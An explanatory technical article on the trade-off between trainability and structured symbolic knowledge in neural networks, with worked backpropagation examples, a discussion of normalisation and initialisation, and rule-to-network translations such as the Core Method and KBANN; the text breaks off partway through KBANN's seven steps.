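# Why neural networks that train well by backpropagation hold structured symbolic knowledge badly

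## Standard neural networks and structured knowledge

An artificial neural network consists of many small units joined by weighted connections. Engineers give it examples, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. In symbolic artificial intelligence, a person instead writes facts and rules in a formal language, usually some form of logic, and a program works out what follows. Networks work well on noisy data such as images and speech, while logic works well for relations and for rules that hold for every object of a kind. Researchers in neural-symbolic integration have tried for decades to combine these strengths in one system.

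In their 2005 survey *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, Sebastian Bader and Pascal Hitzler traced part of the difficulty to the design of ordinary networks. They argued that the design choices that make a network easy to train also make it poorly suited to holding structured knowledge, and that networks without those features tend to lose their ability to learn.

### Units, layers and backpropagation

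A unit takes in several numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each incoming number by the weight of the connection that carries it, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the short paper in *Nature* that made the standard training method popular, used the sigmoid function:

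y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the weighted total and y is the unit's output, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as x increases. A total of 0 gives an output of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12.

A layer is a group of units that compute in parallel from the outputs of the layers below. Input units at the bottom hold the data, and output units at the top hold the answer. Between them are hidden units, whose values the training data does not specify. In the simplest networks, signals travel only upwards.

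Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs, summed over all output units and all examples. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. Backpropagation computes the gradient in two passes. The forward pass computes every unit's output, working from input to output, and the backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus to carry the rates of change back from output to input. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and the process repeats.

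A network with two weights is enough to show this. It has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit in a row, with no biases. The input and the desired output are both 1. The weight into the hidden unit, w₁, starts at 0.5, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit, w₂, starts at 1.

Forward pass:

- The hidden unit's total is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so its output is 0.622.
- The output unit's total is 1 × 0.622 = 0.622, so its output is 0.651.
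- The loss is ½ × (0.651 − 1)² = 0.0610.

Backward pass:

- The loss changes with the final output at the rate 0.651 − 1 = −0.349.
- The slope of a sigmoid is y(1 − y), here 0.651 × 0.349 = 0.227. Multiplying the two rates gives −0.0794, the rate at which the loss changes with the output unit's total.
- For w₂, multiply by the number that w₂ carries: −0.0794 × 0.622 = −0.0494.
- For w₁, go back through w₂ (× 1), through the hidden unit's slope (0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235) and through the input (× 1). The result is −0.0187.

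Both rates are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. A step of size 1 takes w₁ to 0.519 and w₂ to 1.049. The output rises to 0.659 and the loss falls to 0.0582. This drop of about 0.0028 matches the estimate from the gradient, 0.0494² + 0.0187².

The calculation used −0.0794 for both weights. A large network reuses numbers in this way at every unit, so one backward pass gives the rates for millions of weights with not much more computation than the forward pass.

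### Rules, atoms and the consequence operator

Structured knowledge is knowledge whose parts stand in definite roles. Bader and Hitzler use a small knowledge base about property as an example, and two of its rules will do here:

- Owns(y, z) if Gives(x, y, z)
- Can-sell(x, y) if Owns(x, y)

Under these rules, whoever receives a thing owns it, and whoever owns a thing can sell it. Gives, Owns and Can-sell are relations, and the order of their arguments matters. In Gives(x, y, z), x is the giver, y is the receiver and z is the thing given. The letters are variables that range over all objects. They are local to each rule, so y is the receiver in the giving rule and the thing for sale in the selling rule.

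A relation with its places filled is an atom. If named objects fill all the places, it is a ground atom, such as Gives(john, josephine, book). Gives(josephine, john, book) has the same parts but is a different fact, so any system that holds this kind of knowledge has to distinguish the two. It also has to keep track of variables. When the giving rule applies to John's gift, y stands for Josephine and z for the book, so the conclusion has to be Owns(josephine, book), not Owns(john, book). Recording which object currently fills which variable or role is called variable binding.

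First-order logic has objects, relations and variables. In propositional logic, the smallest units are whole statements, each true or false, with no internal structure. Let p stand for "John gives Josephine the book", q for "Josephine owns the book" and r for "Josephine can sell the book". The two rules become "q if p" and "r if q". They are correct but cover only Josephine and her book. If Carl receives a ball, we need three new statements and two new rules.

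One can write out every case in advance. With only the three names john, josephine and book, the giving rule has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ground instances and the selling rule has 9, over 45 possible ground atoms. Most of them make no sense, such as the one where the book gives John to itself. With a hundred names there are 1,010,000 instances, while the first-order version is still two lines long. If the language also contains function symbols, which build new terms out of old ones, as in father-of(x), then father-of(father-of(john)) is a term too, and the list of cases is infinite. Bader and Hitzler treat the difference between propositional and first-order theories as a major dividing line in their field, because propositional theories in practice involve finitely many statements, so a finite network can have a unit for each.

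Rules become something a network could compute once one treats them as a function. Call the two rules plus the fact Gives(john, josephine, book) the program P, and count the fact as a rule without conditions. The consequence operator, T_P, takes a set of ground atoms, supposes them true, and returns the conclusion of every rule instance whose conditions all lie in the set. Start with the set that contains only the gift:

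- I = {Gives(john, josephine, book)}
- T_P(I) = {Gives(john, josephine, book), Owns(josephine, book)}
- T_P(T_P(I)) = {Gives(john, josephine, book), Owns(josephine, book), Can-sell(josephine, book)}

The gift reappears each time because it has no conditions. Can-sell(josephine, book) appears only at the second application, because the selling rule needs an ownership atom in its input and I has none. A third application returns the same three atoms. A set that the operator maps to itself is called a fixed point. *The Semantics of Predicate Logic as a Programming Language* (van Emden and Kowalski, 1976) gave programs of this kind a fixed-point semantics and related it to the older accounts of meaning in proof theory and model theory. For rules without negation, the smallest fixed point contains exactly the ground atoms that follow from the program. So a network whose input and output both code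 sets of atoms, and which turns I into T_P(I), holds the program's knowledge in a sense one can check. Feeding its output back to its input then draws further inferences.

### The four principles and the claim

Bader and Hitzler begin with an admission that a standard neural network is hard to pin down. They then list four things on which all so-called standard systems agree:

- **Real-valued signals.** Only real numbers travel along the connections. No symbol, list or address passes from one unit to another.
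- **Simple units.** Each unit computes a very simple function.
- **Similar units with small activation ranges.** The units all use much the same function, and their outputs stay within a small interval, as a sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1.
- **Limited recursion.** Where signals loop back, they do so in a simple pattern, for instance from the output layer to the input layer, or from a unit to itself.

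The two-weight network above satisfies all four. A non-standard unit breaks at least one. For example, it may multiply large numbers together, so that its output leaves the small interval, or its firing time may carry meaning, as in SHRUTI, a 1993 reasoning network that marks bindings by making units fire together.

Designers who keep to the principles can use powerful learning methods, of which Bader and Hitzler name backpropagation and Hebbian learning. Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens the connection between units that are active at the same time and needs no desired output. Bader and Hitzler add that standard architectures do not easily lend themselves to neural-symbolic integration. Non-standard ones generally make it easier to represent structured knowledge and work with it, but "powerful learning abilities are often lost".

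That is really four premises:

- The principles make learning practical.
- The principles make structured knowledge hard to represent.
- Dropping the principles makes structured knowledge easier to represent.
- Dropping the principles costs learning ability.

Someone might break one of the principles and still get a network with a usable gradient everywhere. The principles would still be good for learning, but breaking one would not have made that network harder to train. Or the difficulty with structured knowledge might be real for the three-layer networks of the 1990s and fade in much larger networks that follow the same principles.

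"Often lost" and "in general" describe a tendency, so one trainable non-standard network does not refute the claim, though many would. Bader and Hitzler were firmer only about particular systems. They wrote that none of the usual learning techniques apply to SHRUTI and two designs from their own circle, though they also reported that SHRUTI's developers had added limited Hebbian learning. Among standard networks, they pointed to systems such as KBANN and CILP, which start from propositional rules and then train on data. These systems had experimental results for their learning, but they handled propositional knowledge, or first-order knowledge over a finite set of objects. The evidence for the trade-off is a pattern across published systems that different groups built for different purposes. The survey contains no proof that the trade-off is unavoidable, and no experiment that tests both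 kinds of network on the same task.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and that networks without internally structured representations give no reason why the two abilities should go together. In a commentary published the same year, drafted as *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), John McCarthy complained of a "propositional fixation" in the networks of the day. His example was a network that classified rooms by features such as whether they contain a stove, but could not be given the fact that a butler's pantry is the room *between* the kitchen and the dining room.

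Backpropagation had handled some relational knowledge by then. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a five-layer network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to switch on the right person or people in its output layer. It trained on 100 of the 104 possible facts and got the remaining four right. Its hidden units learned features that were not explicit in the input. One separated the English from the Italians, another tracked the generation, and another tracked the branch of the family.

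Four test cases are very few, but the result does count against the strong claim that standard networks cannot learn relations at all. Extending those relations to new people remains a problem. Each of the 24 people had their own input and output units, so a new family member would need new units and more training, whereas a first-order rule for "aunt" would cover that person immediately.

### Expressible and learnable

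People arguing over such results often confuse expressibility with learnability. A function is expressible by a network if some setting of the weights computes it. It is learnable if training finds such a setting from examples with a feasible amount of time and data. One working setting, even one worked out by hand, is enough to show that a function is expressible, but showing that it is not expressible requires ruling out every possible setting.

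Rumelhart and colleagues consider the task of detecting whether a row of binary inputs is symmetrical about its centre. A network with no hidden units cannot do this even for a row of two inputs. Its single output unit should switch on for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and stay off for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The unit switches on when its total input is above zero, with weights a and b and bias c. The two symmetrical patterns therefore require c > 0 and a + b + c > 0, which add up to a + b + 2c > 0. The other two patterns require a + c ≤ 0 and b + c ≤ 0, which add up to a + b + 2c ≤ 0. These results contradict each other, so no weights can solve the task, however long the network is trained.

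A network with two hidden units can learn to detect whether a row of six inputs is symmetrical about its centre. Training found a solution after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign at mirrored positions, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero and a negative bias kept the unit off. The weights on each side of the centre were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Each arrangement of one half therefore produced a different sum, which only its mirror image could cancel. The two hidden units had the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetrical pattern switched on one of them, and that unit switched the output off.

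In the case between these two, a good setting of the weights exists but training may not find it. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that gradient descent, which uses the gradients backpropagation computes, is not guaranteed to reach the lowest loss. It can settle in a local minimum, where any small change to the weights raises the loss. In their experience, it seldom got stuck in a poor local minimum. They had met the problem only in networks with just enough connections to perform the task, and adding a few connections usually let training avoid it. A network of the minimum size may therefore be able to express a function that only a somewhat larger one learns reliably.

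For structured knowledge the gap can be wider. A year before the survey, Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler, in *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, applied a theorem that Funahashi had published in 1989. It states that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance above zero, some three-layer network stays within that tolerance everywhere on the region. By coding sets of atoms as real numbers, they showed that the theorem covers every first-order program whose consequence operator is continuous in the right sense, so an approximating network exists for each of these operators. The theorem does not show how to find that network, as they pointed out. By the time of the survey, Bader and Hitzler could cite an algorithm that builds such networks from a given program, with implementations still under way. A person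 can therefore write the weights down, but it remains open whether training on examples would ever arrive at them.

Existence proofs are also easy to produce if one is free to choose what a network's states mean. D'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, call it trivial to represent any knowledge base in a neural network under that condition. The difficulty is finding a representation that fits the data and helps the network learn from it. So the premise that the principles make structure "hard to represent" is weak as a claim about what some network could express, at least for a finite set of objects. It is stronger as a claim about how large the network must be and what training can find.

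"Losing learning ability" can also mean two things. A network may have no usable gradient, or it may train well but lose its built-in structure in the process. Bader and colleagues wrote in 2004 that first-order knowledge tends to lead to non-standard networks, which cannot be trained easily, or at least not by established methods without losing the architecture that gave them their logical meaning. Standard networks can lose built-in structure too, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that rules written directly into the weights may disappear during training, with no mathematical guarantee to prevent it.

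## Why the four principles make gradient learning practical

Bader and Hitzler assert that the four principles make a network trainable, but they do not derive this claim. For backpropagation, the two-weight example already gives most of the derivation, because every rate in its backward pass was a product of slopes, weights and signals. If such a product is near zero, training stalls, and if it is very large, each step overshoots. The principles help keep the product between those extremes, some much more than others.

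### Real-valued signals

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Such units suit logic, since a unit with two inputs of weight 1 computes "and" with a threshold of 1.5 and "or" with a threshold of 0.5.

Suppose the two-weight network now uses threshold units, with both thresholds at zero, and the desired output is changed to 0. The input is 1, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 1, so both units output 1 and the loss is ½. Lowering w₂ to 0.9, or even to 0.1, changes nothing, because the output unit's total is still above zero. Only when w₂ reaches 0 does the loss change, jumping from ½ to 0. The slope of a threshold unit is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. The backward pass multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit it passes through, so a single zero slope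 makes the signal zero for all the weights below.

The outputs 0 and 1 are real numbers, so a network of threshold units technically satisfies the first principle. But backpropagation also needs a unit's output to change gradually as its total input changes. In the 1980s, researchers met this requirement by replacing the threshold with a smooth function such as the sigmoid. Šír, in *A Computational Perspective on Neural-Symbolic Integration*, dates the gap between neural networks and crisp logic to that replacement.

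A short calculation shows the gap. Multiply a sigmoid's total by a factor k before applying the function; the larger k is, the more the curve looks like a threshold. For a total of 1, going from k = 1 to k = 10 moves the output from 0.73 to 0.99995, which is nearly a clean "true". The slope meanwhile falls from 0.197 to 0.00045. The closer a unit comes to a definite yes or no, the less error passes back through it. (Some methods train through real thresholds by substituting an invented slope, a trick that belongs with the logic units discussed later.)

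An ordinary sigmoid has the same trouble when its total is large. Its slope, y(1 − y), is at most 1/4, at a total of 0. At a total of 5 it is 0.007, and at 10 it is about 0.00005. A unit in this flat region is called saturated, and it can be badly wrong and still hardly change. Depth makes this worse. Ten sigmoid layers multiply the error by at most (1/4)¹⁰, about one millionth, unless large weights make up the difference, and large weights tend to push the totals into the flat region. *A Survey on Activation Functions* (2020) reports Glorot and Bengio's finding that sigmoid networks saturate very early in training and that training then fails.

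The usual remedy is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, x). Its slope is 1 when x is positive and 0 when x is negative. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) credit it with faster convergence and better solutions than sigmoid-like units. A ReLU is not smooth at zero and is flat for negative x, so backpropagation evidently works even when some units have zero slope, as long as enough units stay active.

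But a ReLU has no upper limit, which breaks the third principle. Any increasing function that stays within a small interval has to flatten out somewhere, so it cannot keep a useful slope for every input. Designers who chose to keep the slope had to control the range by other means.

### Simple units

With simple units such as sigmoids or ReLUs, the forward pass takes one multiplication per connection and the backward pass takes two: one to carry the error back along the connection and one to compute the gradient for its weight. Without the chain rule, one would have to nudge each weight separately and run the network again. For a small version of the language model GPT-2, with 124 million weights, that means 124 million extra forward passes for one training step.

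So simplicity keeps the backward pass cheap, but it does not decide whether there is one. A complicated unit can take part if someone works out all of its local derivatives. The history of batch normalisation shows this. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, rescale each unit's total, x, using the mean μ and variance σ² of that total over a small batch of examples:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), and then y = γx̂ + β

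The constant ε prevents division by zero, and training adjusts γ and β. The computation is far from simple, because the output for one example now depends on every other example in the batch and the backward pass needs six formulas.

In early experiments they computed the mean and variance outside the gradient calculation, and the model blew up. They explain this with a layer that adds a learned bias b and then subtracts the mean. The gradient ignores the mean's dependence on b, so a step can raise b even though subtracting the mean cancels the increase exactly. The output and the loss stay the same, so the next step raises b again, and b grows without end. Including that dependence makes the derivative more complicated, but training then works.

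### Similar units and small ranges

Suppose the loss near its minimum is

L = ½(a² + 10,000 b²)

where a and b are the distances of two weights from their best values. The curvatures, the rates at which the slopes change, are 1 and 10,000. The gradient is (a, 10,000b), so a step of size η turns a into (1 − η)a and b into (1 − 10,000η)b.

The steep direction limits how large η can be. If η exceeds 0.0002, b grows with every step. At η = 0.0003, b changes sign and doubles in size at each step, so it is about a million times larger after twenty. At η = 0.0001, the error in b disappears in one step, but a shrinks by a factor of only 0.9999 per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

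Unequal signal ranges produce this kind of loss. Suppose a unit only adds up two weighted inputs, which are uncorrelated and both average zero. If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples, then the curvature for each weight is the mean square of its input. Inputs of typical size 1 and 100 give curvatures of 1 and 10,000. Dividing the second input by 100 makes both curvatures 1, and a single gradient step of size 1 then removes the error in both weights. In a deep network, each layer's inputs are the outputs of the layer below, so keeping all units within the same small range does this scaling at every layer.

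Sigmoids had a small range built in. ReLU networks get it partly from initialisation, the choice of random starting weights. He and colleagues follow the variance of the totals upwards through the layers. If each unit has n incoming connections, and the weights are independent with mean zero, then

Var(total in this layer) = n · Var(weight) · (mean square of the inputs)

The inputs are ReLU outputs, and a ReLU sets the negative half of its totals to zero, so the mean square of the inputs is half the variance of the totals one layer down. Each layer multiplies the variance by ½ · n · Var(weight). Setting this factor to 1 gives a weight variance of 2/n.

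Glorot and Bengio's older rule, Xavier initialisation, assumes units that, unlike ReLUs, do not set negative inputs to zero. It gives the weights a variance of 1/n, which in a ReLU network halves the signal's variance at every layer. Over 30 layers the signal's typical size shrinks by a factor of 2¹⁵, about 33,000. He and colleagues trained a 30-layer image classifier with each rule. The network using their rule converged, while the Xavier network stalled with vanishing gradients. With 22 layers both converged, and with 14 layers the final error rates were nearly the same (33.82% and 33.90%), so the advantage depends on depth.

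Similar units also need random starting weights to keep them from learning the same thing. If two hidden units compute the same function and start with identical weights, they produce the same outputs, receive the same error signals and get the same weight updates. They stay identical throughout training, so one of them is redundant.

Initialisation only sets the scale at the start, whereas normalisation layers restore it throughout training. Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalisation on Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Plain Inception took 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding batch normalisation alone cut this to 13.3 million, and also raising the step size fivefold and making several other changes cut it to 2.1 million. Without normalisation, the same fivefold increase made the weights grow until they overflowed.

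When sigmoids replaced the ReLUs, the network without normalisation never did better than chance, one in a thousand. With normalisation it reached 69.8% accuracy, because each unit's total input stayed near zero, where the sigmoid has a usable slope.

Ioffe and Szegedy believed that batch normalisation worked by stopping the distribution of each layer's inputs from shifting during training. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) reports no link between that shift and the gain in performance. It argues instead that normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the loss and its gradient change less abruptly from one point to the next. That fits the quadratic example, where the steepest curvature limited the size of every step.

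### Limited recursion

A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, one step for each item in a sequence. Backpropagation treats it as a deep network with one layer per step and the same weights in every layer. With a single unit, the state at step t is

xₜ = w · σ(xₜ₋₁) + b

Here σ is the sigmoid or a similar function, and σ′ is its slope. A small change in the previous state changes the new state by w · σ′(xₜ₋₁) times as much. This factor is called the gain. By the chain rule, the effect of a state on a much later one is the product of all the gains in between.

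| Gain per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | about 14,000 |

With many units, each gain becomes a Jacobian, a matrix that holds the local slope of every new state value with respect to every old one. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, bound the product of these matrices. Each Jacobian is the weight matrix times the units' slopes. For the sigmoid the slopes are at most 1/4, so if the weight matrix stretches every vector by less than a factor of 4, every Jacobian shrinks the gradient, which decays exponentially. For tanh, a similar S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 with a slope of at most 1, the limit is 1. (They state the condition using the largest eigenvalue, but their bound needs the largest singular value, which measures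 stretching.) Gradients can explode only if the weight matrix stretches some vectors by more than the limit.

Loops are delicate because they apply the same weight matrix repeatedly. In an ordinary deep network, a layer with a gain of 1.1 may partly cancel an earlier layer's gain of 0.9. In a loop, any gain other than 1 compounds, as *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017) points out. Limiting recursion leaves fewer gains to multiply and keeps the pattern simple enough to unroll into layers.

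Pascanu and colleagues control exploding gradients with little extra computation by rescaling the gradient whenever its length exceeds a set limit, so that one huge step cannot throw the weights far away. Without σ and b, the state after t steps is x₀wᵗ. For x₀ = 1 and t = 100, its slope with respect to w is about 1.25 million at w = 1.1 and 0.003 at w = 0.9, so no single step size suits both.

Vanishing gradients are harder to prevent than exploding ones. A penalty on large weights can prevent explosions by holding the gain below 1, but this guarantees that gradients vanish and that anything the network stores fades exponentially, so it cannot keep a long memory. According to *Recurrent neural networks* (2024), efforts to solve this problem drove most of the later development of recurrent designs. *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025) extends the analysis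 to networks that operate on graphs and still requires a gain close to 1 at every layer.

### What current networks have relaxed

Many modern networks depart from the principles, and most of the departures help training or leave it unharmed.

The most important of these is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, so the next layer receives h + f(h) instead of f(h). Each layer then multiplies the error passed back through it by 1 plus the slope of f. If that slope is 0.01, a plain stack of 100 layers multiplies the error by 10⁻²⁰⁰, while a residual stack multiplies it by 2.7. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, describe residual connections and normalisation as instrumental in making very deep networks trainable. However, because each layer adds to the running sum, the sum grows with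 depth and the signals no longer stay within a small interval.

Gating relaxes the rule about simple units. In the SwiGLU layers of the Llama language models, one weighted sum multiplies a smooth function of another. A product is easy to differentiate because its slope with respect to each factor is the other factor. This also makes the gain depend on the size of the signals.

The units in a network also don't have to be alike. Kaiming He and colleagues gave the ReLU a learned slope for negative totals, with a separate slope for each channel (a group of units that look for the same feature across the image). The error rate of their 14-layer network fell from 33.82% to 32.64%. The layers learned different slopes, averaging about 0.6 in the first layer and between 0.1 and 0.3 in most later ones. One shared slope per layer did almost as well, at 32.71%, so most of the gain came from letting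 the function adapt and very little from variety within a layer.

Of the four principles, only the first looks close to indispensable for exact backpropagation, and it need only provide a usable slope over the range where most signals lie. Even that does not guarantee success, since a network can have a smooth gradient everywhere and still fail to learn a function such as parity, which is whether the number of ones in its input is odd. Very deep networks do not strictly need residual connections or normalisation. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, cites 2018 work in which Xiao and colleagues trained networks of 10,000 layers with no architectural aids, only carefully chosen starting weights.

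Relying on initialisation alone can lower accuracy considerably. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that an image classifier reached 82.3% accuracy with normalisation. Without it, two methods that rely on starting values, Fixup and SkipInit, reached 77.2% and 74.1%, even after a search for the best step size.

### Training without normalisation

Zhu and colleagues had a better replacement. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, mostly use layer normalisation, which rescales the values for each word or image patch separately. When they plotted the inputs of such layers against the outputs, the points from deeper layers formed an S-shaped curve much like tanh. So they removed the normalisation and put in a function they call Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

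DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

Training adjusts α, β and γ in DyT, which needs no averages. Llama-style language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, trained with DyT on 200 billion tokens (word fragments), ended with losses within 0.01 of the versions with normalisation. The starting value of α needed some tuning and had to be smaller for wider models. In early tests, DyT was a poor substitute for batch normalisation in older image networks.

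This brings back the bounded, S-shaped unit. When Zhu and colleagues used αx without the tanh, training of their two image classifiers diverged. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* that a straight line failed to train, but the same line clipped at fixed upper and lower limits reached about 82% accuracy. Unbounded functions also worked if they grew slowly enough, as logarithms do. Making a function flat around zero, where most signals lie, recreated the threshold problem. Accuracy fell as the flat stretch widened, and training diverged when it reached three units either side of zero.

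Saturation does much less damage here than in a plain sigmoid network because the S-shaped function sits on a side branch, and the residual connection carries the error past it. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculates the remaining damage for networks at the start of training. Each block (one round of a transformer's computation) multiplies the squared gradient by 1 plus a small extra term. The size of this term depends on q, the mean square of the running sum, which grows in proportion to depth. With layer normalisation the term is proportional to 1/q, but with a tanh-like function it shrinks only as 1/√q, because the fraction of values close enough to zero to have a non-negligible slope falls at that rate.

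The difference compounds with depth. Suppose block b increases the squared gradient by a fraction 0.2/b in one network and 0.2/√b in the other. After 100 blocks, the squared gradient has grown by a factor of about 2.7 in the first and 37 in the second. A constant increase of 0.2 per block would give a factor of 83 million. In tests on image transformers, Alekseev found the tanh-like versions more sensitive to depth and starting weights, especially when α started high. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that α needs tuning. The theory assumes very wide layers and idealised inputs, but its predictions were usually within 25% of the measured values in the middle and deep layers of a 128-block network.

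Other results suggest that the bounded functions do not make the training data easier to fit. Chen and colleagues found that their best function, Derf, beat layer normalisation on several test sets but ended with a higher training loss. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) compared DyT with layer normalisation in a GPT-2-style model with 64 million weights. Measured by loss on held-out text, DyT did 27.3% better with 1 million training tokens and 18.8% worse with 118 million. The share of tanh inputs that were saturated was 49% with the smaller dataset and 23% with the larger one. With little data, the model with layer normalisation memorised its training text, while saturation hindered memorisation in the DyT model, but with more data saturation hindered learning. All of Verma's runs were short and used fewer than two tokens per weight, so they do not contradict the parity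 that Zhu and colleagues found in much longer training.

Verma also had trouble with gating. Two of six Llama-style runs with DyT never improved on their starting loss. All three test runs converged when the SwiGLU gate was replaced, but two of three still failed when either of two other Llama components was removed. Verma thinks this is probably because the gate multiplies two signals, which produces large values that push the tanh into its flat region. The evidence is only suggestive because the comparison had just nine runs, and Zhu and colleagues did train much larger Llama models, using a tuned α and an extra learned scale after the input layer.

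Most work on large models still adds or rearranges normalisation. *SimpleGPT* (2026) describes a design that normalises at four places, and *SpanNorm* (2026) reports that a model with 128 layers and 6.5 billion weights diverged with one arrangement of the normalisation layers and trained well with another.

Networks also seem to need normalisation more during training than afterwards. Kanavalau and colleagues started small language models with ordinary normalisation and gradually replaced it with a fixed rescaling. The loss ended only 0.7% to 1.5% higher, provided the last normalisation layer stayed in place. Without that layer, a model that already gives the right word the highest score can lower its loss by scaling up all its outputs, so the outputs grow rapidly. An extra penalty that held the scale near a target largely stopped this growth.

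*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a similar removal of normalisation from a model of GPT-2's size, done so that a program could check the model's workings exactly. Over 5,000 further training steps, fixed maps replaced all 25 normalisation layers, and the loss rose by only 0.0087. A model trained from scratch with a different substitute ended with a loss about 0.11 worse. A network without normalisation can therefore express almost the same function, but in this case training reached it more easily when the network started with normalisation.

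## Propositional rules in a standard network

Propositional knowledge is the easiest structured knowledge to put into a network, because each statement can have its own unit, with an output of 1 for true and 0 for false. This idea is four decades older than the popular form of backpropagation. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, noted that a nerve cell either fires or does not, and let each firing stand for a proposition. They proved that propositional expressions about earlier firings describe every network without loops, and that each such expression has a network that computes it.

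McCulloch and Pitts's worked example is an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, while longer contact feels only cold. In their network, the "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and then stopped. The "cold" cell fires only if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. They worked out all the connections by hand and assumed the network's structure never changes. Their theory shows what such networks can express but contains no procedure for learning.

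### One hidden unit per rule

The two-input "and" and "or" units extend to any number of conditions. With weights of 1, the "and" of k conditions needs a threshold of k − ½, while the "or" still needs ½. In an "and", a condition that has to be false gets a weight of −1 and does not count towards k. For "B and C and D and not E", the threshold is 2.5. The total is 3 when all four conditions hold, and 2 or less otherwise.

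A single unit can therefore represent any one rule, but not every set of rules. Suppose q follows from a and b together, and also from c and d together, but from no other pair. A single unit with threshold θ would need weights that satisfy w_a + w_b > θ and w_c + w_d > θ, but also w_a + w_c ≤ θ and w_b + w_d ≤ θ. No such weights exist, because adding the first two inequalities gives w_a + w_b + w_c + w_d > 2θ, while adding the last two gives w_a + w_b + w_c + w_d ≤ 2θ. The network therefore needs a layer of units for the rules between input and output.

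Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke built networks of this kind in 1994, using an approach later called the Core Method. As Bader and Hitzler explain, the network computes the program's consequence operator T_P rather than storing the program's text. It has an input unit and an output unit for each atom and a hidden unit for each rule.

Take the statements from Josephine's case again: p (John gives her the book), q (she owns it) and r (she can sell it). Add s (she buys the book) and t (she is an adult), and let the program be:

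- p
- t
- q if p
- q if s
- r if q and t

The network has five input units, five hidden units and five output units, and every weight is 1. The two facts have no conditions, so their hidden units have a threshold of −½ and are always on. The hidden units for the two q rules have a threshold of ½, and the hidden unit for the r rule has a threshold of 1½. Every output unit is an "or" with a threshold of ½. Each output unit links back to the input unit for the same atom.

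| Pass | Input atoms on | Rule units on | Output atoms on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | p; t | p, t |
| 2 | p, t | p; t; q if p | p, t, q |
| 3 | p, t, q | p; t; q if p; r if q and t | p, t, q, r |
| 4 | p, t, q, r | the same four | p, t, q, r |

Each pass applies T_P once, and the network reaches the fixed point by the fourth pass. Without negation, a network that starts with all atoms off can only turn atoms on, so a program with n atoms settles within n passes. Negation can prevent settling. For example, the one-rule program "p if not p" switches p on and off forever, so the result about settling holds only for programs of a restricted form.

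Conversely, Antić (2024) proved in *Neural Logic Programs and Neural Nets* that every network of threshold units is equivalent to a program with one weighted rule per unit, assuming that a unit stays on once it has fired. Antić also points out that backpropagation needs units that can take values other than 0 and 1.

### KBANN's seven steps

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, made rule networks trainable by using sigmoid units. They credited the construction to earlier work, including that of McCulloch and Pitts, and claimed the idea of training such a network as their own contribution. Their system, KBANN, converts an expert's roughly correct rules into a network, which backpropagation then corrects using examples.

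One of their illustrations has five rules:

- A if B and Z
- B if C and D
- B if E and F and G
- Z if Y and not X
- Y if S and T

The translation goes as follows.

1. **Rewrite.** B has two rules with several conditions each, so each rule gets an intermediate conclusion of its own. B now follows from B′ or from B″, where B′ needs C and D, and B″ needs E, F and G. Otherwise a mixture such as C, E and F could switch B on.
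2. **Map.** Each conclusion becomes a unit. Conditions get a weight of w, or −w if negated. An "and" unit with P positive conditions gets a bias of (P − ½)w, which the unit subtracts from its total, and an "or" unit gets w/2. Towell and Shavlik usually set w to 4, a value that worked well in their trials. The biases are then 6 for A, B′ and Y, 10 for B″, and 2 for B and Z.
3. **Number the levels.** A unit's level is the length of the longest path to it from an input. B′, B″ and Y are at level 1, B and Z at level 2, and A at level 3.
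4. **Add hidden units**, if the user asks for them, at the levels the user names.
5. **Add input units** for features that the expert considers relevant but the rules leave out.
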